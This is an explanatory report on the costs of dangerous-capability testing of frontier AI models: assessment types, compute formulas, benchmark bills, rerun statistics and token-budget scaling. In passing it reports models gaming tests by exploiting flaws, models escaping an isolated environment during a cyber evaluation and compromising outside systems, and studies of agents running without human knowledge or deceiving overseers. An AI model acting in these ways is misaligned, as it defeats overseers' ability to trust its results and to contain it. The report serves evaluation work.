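# What It Costs to Test Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

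## What is a dangerous capability assessment, and what counts as its cost?

A dangerous capability assessment is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. This report covers tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, both before and after release. The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, may be the developer's own staff, a government institute, a nonprofit or a paid firm.

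Most testing falls in a few areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for tracking severe risks, lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the building of new models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report in which the industry body Frontier Model Forum surveys its members' practices, covers nearly the same areas and adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

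*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges, but more for a state that has them. An evaluator therefore has to specify an actor, a harmful outcome, and what that actor could already do without the model. The choice of outcome affects the cost of the test. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so most of the test can too. Turning a written protocol into a pathogen takes materials and hands-on skill, so a convincing biology test eventually needs people in a laboratory.

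### Why anyone pays for this

Developers test because their own policies tie decisions to the results. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones, and therefore gave it the same protections as an earlier model. By contrast, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment of a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capability. Ruling out an ability is expensive because, although one success shows that a model has it, a failure shows little until somebody has tried hard to get a success.

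Law is a growing reason to run these assessments. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from the research group MINT, describes further duties. The EU code requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, and from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside compliance audits. A compliance audit is different from a capability test, though it may rely on one. For now, safety testing depends on companies working voluntarily with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that those outsiders often get limited access to the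 model and little time.

### The kinds of assessment, roughly from cheapest to dearest

Nobody has published prices for all the kinds on one scale, so the order here is approximate.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of assessment. A program gives the model questions on a subject such as virology and scores its answers. However, answering questions well is only loosely related to causing harm, and top models now score so close to the maximum on many sets that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

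In an agentic task, the model works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. A scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and memory and manages its steps. An attempt is one try by one model at one task, and a full pass is one attempt at every task in a suite with one scaffold. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for its newest models on several suites of agentic cyber tasks. Developers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. Test-time compute is the computing a model may spend while working on a task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports public prices for a full pass ranging from cents to thousands of dollars, depending on the combination of model, scaffold and token budget.

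In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and test what help the model will give them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends it for finding new risks, which researchers can then measure more systematically. Most of the cost is the time of these specialists, who are scarce.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. It is slow and expensive, but it can overturn the conclusion of a cheaper test. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the multistage work. An evaluator who tested only written protocols would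 have drawn a more alarming conclusion.

The broadest assessments review a whole company's practices, including monitoring, security and incident response as well as model capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examines whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. The testing firm Apollo Research argues for such reviews in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that tests on the finished model come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends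 that this work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would make assessment an ongoing staff cost instead of an occasional purchase. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October 2026. OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said it fell far short of what the company had promised.

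Company reviews are not always expensive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document and called the review relatively lightweight. Having three people read one report may well cost less than running a suite of hard agentic tests.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments differently, by what they can establish:

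- A relative capability assessment asks whether a new model is weaker than, or much like, one that the developer has already judged safe. It relies mostly on automated tests and takes days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has this shape: the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, so stronger models serve as the reference.
- A bottleneck assessment tests a specific skill that experts think stands between an actor and the harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For a model near a threshold it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.
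- A threat simulation assessment plays out a large part of the attack from end to end, often as an uplift trial. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that they are feasible for every model.

A developer can stop at whichever of these stages is enough for the model being tested. A model plainly behind the frontier may need only a few days of automated testing, so developers bear the full expense only for models that might have dangerous capabilities.

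### One assessment, from threat model to report

Imagine a nonprofit that wants to know whether a new model could let a small criminal group break into a hospital's network.

An assessment of an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks begins with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they can already do, and where they usually get stuck. The cost of this step is the time of people who know how such attacks work. Engineers then build the tasks, which are simulated networks with flaws to find and an automatic check of whether the attack worked. They must also confirm that each task is solvable and has no trivial shortcut.

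The next component is the human baseline, which measures how well, or how fast, skilled people do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit does this for its own suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It contracts professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and averages the times of those who succeed. Failed attempts don't count toward that average, though METR presumably still pays for them. The baseline is used to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR fits a curve of success probability against human task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the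 difficulty of the task rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

Once the new model arrives, evaluators begin elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. METR does this on a small separate set of tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Developers may also prepare a version of the model that seldom refuses, because a refusal hides an ability that a determined attacker could recover. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. The Forum advises matching the effort that a realistic adversary would make, which leaves a lot to judgement and budgets.

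The compute cost comes from the main run. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 attempts in all, which implies a suite of roughly 170 tasks. In theory the run takes a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and runs have to be restarted.

People have to read the transcripts after a test. Models sometimes score by exploiting a flaw in the test, so METR looks for this with keyword searches, other language models and manual checks. Several human reviewers then go through the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the model ran out of tokens. The process takes METR at least one to two weeks from getting access to the model to having a result.

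Every part of an assessment needs security, which is easy to leave out of a budget. Evaluators have to contain the models they test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal cyber evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Evaluators also have to protect the valuable secrets they hold. After two incidents in the spring, METR (2026) hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside consultancy and planned to add a full-time engineer.

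Last comes the write-up, including the reasoning that connects scores to risk, and often a round of comments from the developer.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Some of these steps produce a test that the evaluator can reuse, while others must be repeated for each new model. The prices in this table are round numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Type of cost | Invented price |
|---|---|---|
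| Threat model | Fixed | $50,000 |
| Task building | Fixed | $550,000 |
| Human baseline | Fixed | $300,000 |
| Secure test environment | Fixed | $100,000 |
| Elicitation | Marginal | $15,000 |
| Compute | Marginal | $20,000 |
| Transcript reading | Marginal | $10,000 |
| Writing up | Marginal | $5,000 |

The fixed cost comes to $1,000,000 and the marginal cost to $50,000. What one assessment costs then depends on how long the test stays useful:

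**cost per model = fixed cost / number of models tested before the test goes stale + marginal cost**

If the hypothetical test lasts for 20 models, testing each one costs $100,000, made up of a $50,000 share of the fixed cost and $50,000 in marginal cost. The total rises to $175,000 per model if the test lasts for eight models and $300,000 if it lasts for four. At four models, halving the marginal cost would save $25,000 per model, while keeping the test useful for four more would save $125,000. Extending a test's useful life saves much more than cheaper tokens when fixed costs dominate, but the reverse is true when compute is the larger cost.

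Tests become outdated quickly. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its public log shows eight models added between February 3 and that date. This count is crude because METR had also used the suite on older models, and the suite still works for weaker ones. But for frontier models, the denominator looks closer to eight than to 80.

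The identity also simplifies how costs recur. Security staff draw salaries every year, however many models they protect. Evaluators can reuse parts of an old suite in the next one. And because elicitation techniques keep improving after a model's release, an evaluator may have to retest it and pay the marginal cost again.

### Whose money, and at what price

Suppose the $20,000 for compute in the table is the list price, the rate any customer pays. If the developer donates the usage as API credits, an allowance for using its models over the internet, the evaluator pays nothing. The developer still pays for the chips and electricity needed to serve the model. That cost is probably below list price, but outsiders cannot see it. If the chips would otherwise have served paying customers, the developer also loses that revenue. There are therefore at least three defensible prices for the same run,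 including zero. Salaried staff time is also hard to price, because weeks spent on an assessment cost money but generate no invoice.

An evaluator can pay far less for model usage than its list price. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and over three weeks used credits worth about $600,000 at list price. A developer had granted the credits for free, so the theft may not have cost METR anything in usage fees. METR said the free supply was one reason nobody noticed, because it wasn't paying for the tokens and so had no natural ceiling on spending.

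Few cost figures are public, partly because work done in-house or on donated credits leaves no bill to publish. Most public leaderboards, as Hugging Face points out, give accuracy without cost. Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and METR keeps sensitive business information behind internal barriers. Outside reviewers may not control what they publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and METR expects different terms in future. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits with 47 co-authors, says outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. It is no easier for them to check the cost of the testing behind those claims.

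## What does the computing for one round of agentic tests cost?

At list price, an evaluator can work out the compute bill for a round of agentic tests from a short formula:

**compute cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × number of scaffolds tried) + rented processors + automated grading**

Renting processors is a significant cost when the task needs heavy computing, for example when the model under test has to train another model. For automated grading, evaluators pay for a language model to judge the work, unless a simple program can check the answer, as in a hacking challenge where the tested model has to find a hidden string.

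Developers charge more per token for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. Agents use mostly input tokens because the scaffold normally sends the model the whole history of the attempt at each step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents doing construction finance, about 97% of tokens were input. Most of an agent's input repeats the previous step, so developers offer a third, much lower price for cached input, which is text that the model has just processed.

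### A worked example

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. An evaluator who gave this model a suite about the size of METR's, with 170 tasks and six attempts at each in one scaffold, would run 1,020 attempts. This example assumes that each attempt uses 1.7 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the averages implied by totals that Hugging Face quotes for MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering.

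| Item | No caching | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per attempt | $13.60 | $1.67 |
| Output, per attempt | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Total, per attempt | $21.60 | $9.67 |
| Total, 1,020 attempts | about $22,000 | about $9,900 |

Testing with a second scaffold would double the totals. The assumed number of tokens per attempt affects them even more. Attempts in *CFAgentBench* averaged only about 50,000 input and 1,500 output tokens, and 1,020 attempts of that size would cost less than $500 on the same model.

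The choice of model can affect the cost as much. *CFAgentBench* reports that its 200 attempts cost $0.78 to $2.98 on models whose weights anyone can download, and that the same tokens would cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's price. Prices differ less among leading developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million when cached.

### Published bills

The largest itemised bill here is for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. One of the benchmarks, GAIA, has questions that combine web search with reasoning.

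Three other tests concern AI research. *PaperBench* (2025) has a model replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives models 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering problems.

Three more papers concern hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) runs models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from security competitions. *SecProbe* (2026) tests coding agents on software vulnerabilities. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measures whether agents attacking a system avoid revealing themselves.

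| Test | What the figure covers | Compute cost | Models or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 attempts, 9 models, 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 | September 2025 prices |
| GAIA | One full pass, 165 tasks | up to $2,829 | Leaderboard as of early 2026 |
| PaperBench | One full pass with grading, 20 papers | about $9,500 | OpenAI's o1, 2025 |
| MLE-bench | One full pass, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024 |
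| RE-Bench | Processors only, one full pass, 7 problems | $140 to $840 | April 2026 rental rate |
| Cybench | Three full passes by one model | $37 to $95 | July 2026 |
| SecProbe | One full pass by each of 9 models in 2 scaffolds, 353 tasks | about $5,000 budgeted | September 2026 |
| StealthBench | 771 attempts with grading, 8 models, 14 tasks | $345 | July 2026 |

The dollar totals for PaperBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench are partly based on Hugging Face's own conversions of chip time, at $1.50 an hour for an A10 (an older Nvidia chip) and $2.50 an hour for the more powerful H100. The Cybench range leaves out two models that refused nearly everything, as well as runs with a lower spending cap.

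Only the hacking tests measure a dangerous capability directly, and they use small, contained exercises. The AI research tests are stand-ins for self-improvement, and a model that does well in Kaggle competitions might still be of little help to a frontier developer's research staff. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including GAIA, measures no dangerous capability, and Kapoor and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields they left for later. Its costs are still relevant because running an agent on an airline booking task involves the same kinds of expense as running one on a network intrusion.

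None of the totals includes every computing cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) describes the leaderboard's costs as API fees, which would leave out the hundreds of rented virtual machines that ran the agents. Kassianik and colleagues also exclude their servers and storage. OpenAI donated credits to the leaderboard, so its team presumably paid less than $40,000.

Evaluators also save money by skipping runs. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

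Figures for what developers spend on pre-release tests are harder to find. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 page lists scores on two cyber tests, each at the highest available effort setting, with no running costs beside them.

### How dated are these prices?

The larger figures are based on old prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly twice what Anthropic now charges for Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. Tokens for o1-preview account for about $2,800 of the MLE-bench figure. The same number of tokens would cost $1,620 on Fable 5.2, even without caching.

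PaperBench's figure, which assumes $400 of model usage per paper, looks even more dated. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which ran agents on PaperBench and a smaller version of MLE-bench, reports average costs of $4.90 to $54.90 per task. At the top of that range, attempting all 20 papers would cost about $1,100 instead of $8,000.

But cheaper tokens don't guarantee a cheaper pass, because a newer model may use more of them. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected costs in June 2026 from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold. A pass of GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5, $297 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,305 with a model listed as Claude 5. Ndzomga had found a median of $140 across the older runs. One pass of a set of 517 coding tasks involving images cost between $641 and $2,270. So one pass of a demanding agentic test by a frontier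 model still costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, much as it did a year earlier.

Some of the bill doesn't depend on token prices. Each MLE-bench attempt may occupy a processor for 24 hours, so a pass needs 1,800 processor-hours, or $2,700 at Hugging Face's rate. That was about half of the original bill and would be well over half at today's token prices. RE-Bench allows eight hours per problem on one to six H100s, so a full pass takes between 56 and 336 processor-hours. Model usage costs extra, as do the human experts METR timed on the same problems.

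Grading can also be expensive when the work is open-ended. PaperBench scores replications against 8,316 criteria. Grading with a small model costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20 papers. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is twice the cost of the attempts.

### Why one study cost $345 and another $40,000

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about 116 times as much as StealthBench, mostly because it involved 28 times as many attempts. Each attempt also cost about four times as much, at $1.84 compared with $0.45.

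Dawson and Wood kept attempts cheap by building 14 small web applications, each with a flaw to find, and stopping the agent after 50 turns. Six of their eight models were also inexpensive and non-frontier. Before grading, an attempt cost from $0.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus to $0.71 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with reasoning switched off because the tools required it. Grading cost $62, or 18% of the total, even though three models judged nearly every transcript.

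Kassianik and colleagues controlled costs more directly by stopping any attempt at Cybench that spent more than $2.10. Three attempts at each of the 39 challenges therefore could not cost much more than $246. Actual costs were far lower. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges for $42, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% for $95.

These are real tests of hacking skill, and a graduate student could afford to run them. But they are short and have tight limits. A model that fails within 50 turns might succeed in 500, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a serious capability can't rely on these tests alone.

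### Why one pass is not enough

Language models are partly random, so a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran coding agents on 45 hard tasks under identical conditions and found that a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of them. They also cite an earlier study in which ten identical runs on a larger benchmark gave scores up to 6 percentage points apart. The paper that introduced PaperBench also reports high variance on individual papers and recommends several runs.

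Most of the bills above cover one attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times, which it considers statistically credible, would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. With eight runs, evaluating a single agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000. By April 2026 the leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

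Whether eight runs is the right number depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For an average score, the benefit of extra runs shrinks quickly. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of *k* runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√*k*. That is 0.75 points for four runs and about 0.5 for eight, which cost twice as much. Extra runs also don't make up for having too few tasks. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

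Danger is often a question about the best attempt rather than the average one. An attacker who can retry for free needs only one success. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *k* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success, and 59 attempts have a 95% chance. At the prices in the worked example, 59 attempts at one task would cost between $570 and $1,274, depending on caching, and 59 attempts at each of the 170 tasks would cost roughly $97,000 to $217,000. Testers don't need that many attempts at every task, but they can afford them for a few tasks whose results would change a decision about release.

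Testers can also use the same runs to measure whether a model succeeds every time, which gives a very different result. Hugging Face reports that on one customer service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight.

### How much the scaffold changes the bill

Hugging Face describes a $22,000 sweep by a project called Exgentic, in which costs varied 33-fold between agent configurations working on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes this spread to the choice of scaffold, but if the configurations also used different models, part of it would come from differences in token prices.

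To separate the scaffold's effect on cost from the model's, Liu and Han ran the same seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds. They compared costs for the five models with a list price. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. The differences came from how long the instructions sent with every step were, how much history the scaffold kept, and how many steps the model took. A scaffold that sends little text at each step can still be the most expensive if the model needs many more steps.

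That is far below 33-fold, but all three scaffolds were polished products. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one model, on a single task, used 139 times as many tokens in its worst scaffold as in its best. For a whole suite in mature scaffolds, a factor of up to four seems a better planning assumption than 33, though it may not be for a newly built scaffold.

More expensive runs often don't score higher. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40% for $1,577. The most expensive GAIA run on the leaderboard scored 28.5%, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run matched or beat the most expensive one.

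Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in the same models and found that in 21 of 36 cases, higher effort did not improve accuracy. This is limited evidence about current models, because the comparison covered four models from 2025 and "high" effort for Anthropic's models meant an allowance of only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

Newer evidence from Cybench, by contrast, suggests that spending more can raise scores, at least for hacking. Kassianik and colleagues took finished attempts and counted any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. Removing that limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4%, DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10 points and GPT-5.5's by less than 3. So a more expensive configuration may not improve scores at all, but letting a good one run longer can improve them a lot. How far that continues with much larger token budgets is a question about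 longer tasks.

### Paying for the best achievable score

An evaluator doing elicitation wants the highest score the model can reach, whereas someone choosing a coding assistant can look for good value. The highest score is hard to find because the evidence on scaffolds suggests that spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, and nobody knows in advance which scaffold will work best.

No scaffold led consistently in Liu and Han's tests. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat a rival by 14 points with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also found, across 66 configurations, that the best scaffold depends on both the model and the task. But it counted only one run per task, so some of its differences may be noise. Liu and Han found that rerunning the same scaffold changed about as many outcomes as switching to a different one.

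Adapting the scaffold to the task seems to help more reliably. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks. Connecting the scaffold to the test badly can greatly lower a model's score. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with a full one. An outside evaluator with a few days of access could easily make that kind of mistake and report that the model is weak.

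Running the full test with four scaffolds would cost about $88,000 at the uncached price in the worked example. Evaluators can save money by first comparing the scaffolds on a small set of tasks, as METR does when it chooses one. One attempt by each of four scaffolds at 45 tasks would cost about $3,900. But a comparison of that size misses a 12-point difference about half the time, so the evaluator may well pick the wrong scaffold. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the chosen scaffold's average ability, which is a reason to rerun it on fresh tasks.

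Another approach is to spend heavily on very few tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To find the upper limit of what an agent can do, they would rather give it one hard, realistic task, help it past incidental obstacles and read the logs closely. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. Their own agent built a phone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and 97.5% of the total went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. If an agent failed at a task like these, that would not prove it lacked the ability, even if the attempt cost $20,000.

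Some barriers to elicitation are unrelated to the compute budget, and a very low bill can be a sign that the model refused most of the test. On Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, at a cost of $1.55. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, the same model scored 87.2%, although other things may have changed between the two runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, at a cost of $1.64. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic routes many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, so an evaluator who simply paid list price might be testing a different model for much of the run.

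## How do computing costs grow as models take on longer tasks?

Models generally need more tokens to finish longer tasks, so evaluators have to raise their spending limits as tasks get longer. A limit that was more than enough for last year's models can stop this year's models before they finish. The most detailed evidence on how much this matters comes from several studies of test-time compute published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

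### Raising the limit

In March, AISI and the security testing firm Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold condensed the history during each attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models used budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size productively, while older ones gained less. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

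In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other fields. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, using one simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could resubmit its answer many times. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the limit above what published evaluations typically allow.

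| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
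| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering are also easy to misread. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of the whole programme, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains can still look small because some published evaluations already allow well over a million tokens and so capture most of that increase, which an evaluator who stopped at a million would miss.

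HealthBench scores hardly improved with extra tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Cyber tests fit that description well, which makes them more expensive to run. Written biology questions give a model much less to check against, so large token budgets may matter less there, though none of these studies tested that.

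### Why a capped score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The score at a given budget is then:

**score at *t* tokens = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens / all attempts**

As *t* grows, this number can rise or stay level but can't fall, because a success at 3 million tokens still counts at 30 million. If an evaluator stops a model at 2.5 million tokens, a failure shows only that the model needed more tokens or couldn't do the task at all. The capped score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup. This depends on counting the first success, even if the model later does worse. That rule suits hacking, because an attacker who has broken in doesn't lose the result by carrying on. It suits medical advice less well, because models on HealthBench sometimes reached a good answer and then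 replaced it with a worse one.

A score measured under a token limit is close to a model's real ceiling only if the score has nearly stopped rising by that limit. McFadyen and colleagues called remaining growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off, apparently because it was too weak to get further. Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but it had already completed most of the steps.

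Evaluators often keep adding compute until a model's score levels off, then report that level. METR (2026) points out that this level isn't well defined if the score never levels off. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) offers an explanation of why that now happens. Early reasoning models improved with more tokens only up to roughly the largest number they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that number, and Tillman thinks developers have begun to master this only within the past year. Outsiders don't know how much compute a model used per task in training, so they can't predict where its score will level off.

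Each further gain in score takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's March results, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern in four agent systems on four benchmarks. All four kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but beyond some point each tenfold increase helped less than the one before.

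*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Diminishing returns therefore set in at larger budgets over time, so they don't put a fixed limit on the cost of testing.

### The same models at two budgets

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, though at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. AISI calculates them with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the limit low to compare models over time, and because without it the newest models solve so much of the suite that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

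The July analysis estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million.

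The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact numbers. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took eight or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. For most tasks, the human times were also expert estimates, not measurements. AISI appears to have calculated the low-budget horizons by cutting off longer runs, but METR notes that an agent may work differently if it is told its budget in advance, as people do when they have a day instead of a week. A model told it had 2.5 million tokens might have used them better, which would narrow the gap.

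AISI estimates that the attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed with a budget of 2.5 million. With larger budgets, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

To relate tokens to task length, AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. It fitted a power law:

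**tokens needed = constant × (human working time)^*b***

AISI estimates that the exponent *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI also gives rounded examples in which a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions and a week's work uses billions. These figures don't fit the exponent. The table is based on an assumed figure of exactly 1 million tokens for an hour-long task, with the rest calculated from the power law.

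| Human time | AISI's example | Tokens if *b* = 0.7 | Tokens if *b* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | thousands | 57,000 | 17,000 |
| One hour | millions | 1 million | 1 million |
| One 40-hour week | billions | 13 million | 40 million |

A thousandfold increase in token use as tasks lengthen from a minute to an hour implies a scaling exponent of about 1.7, and another thousandfold increase from an hour to a working week implies about 1.9. With an exponent of 1.0, a week-long task would use a billion tokens only if a one-minute task used about 400,000, which is more than "thousands" usually suggests. In July, AISI said the full analysis was forthcoming, and the summary doesn't give the constant or explain the mismatch.

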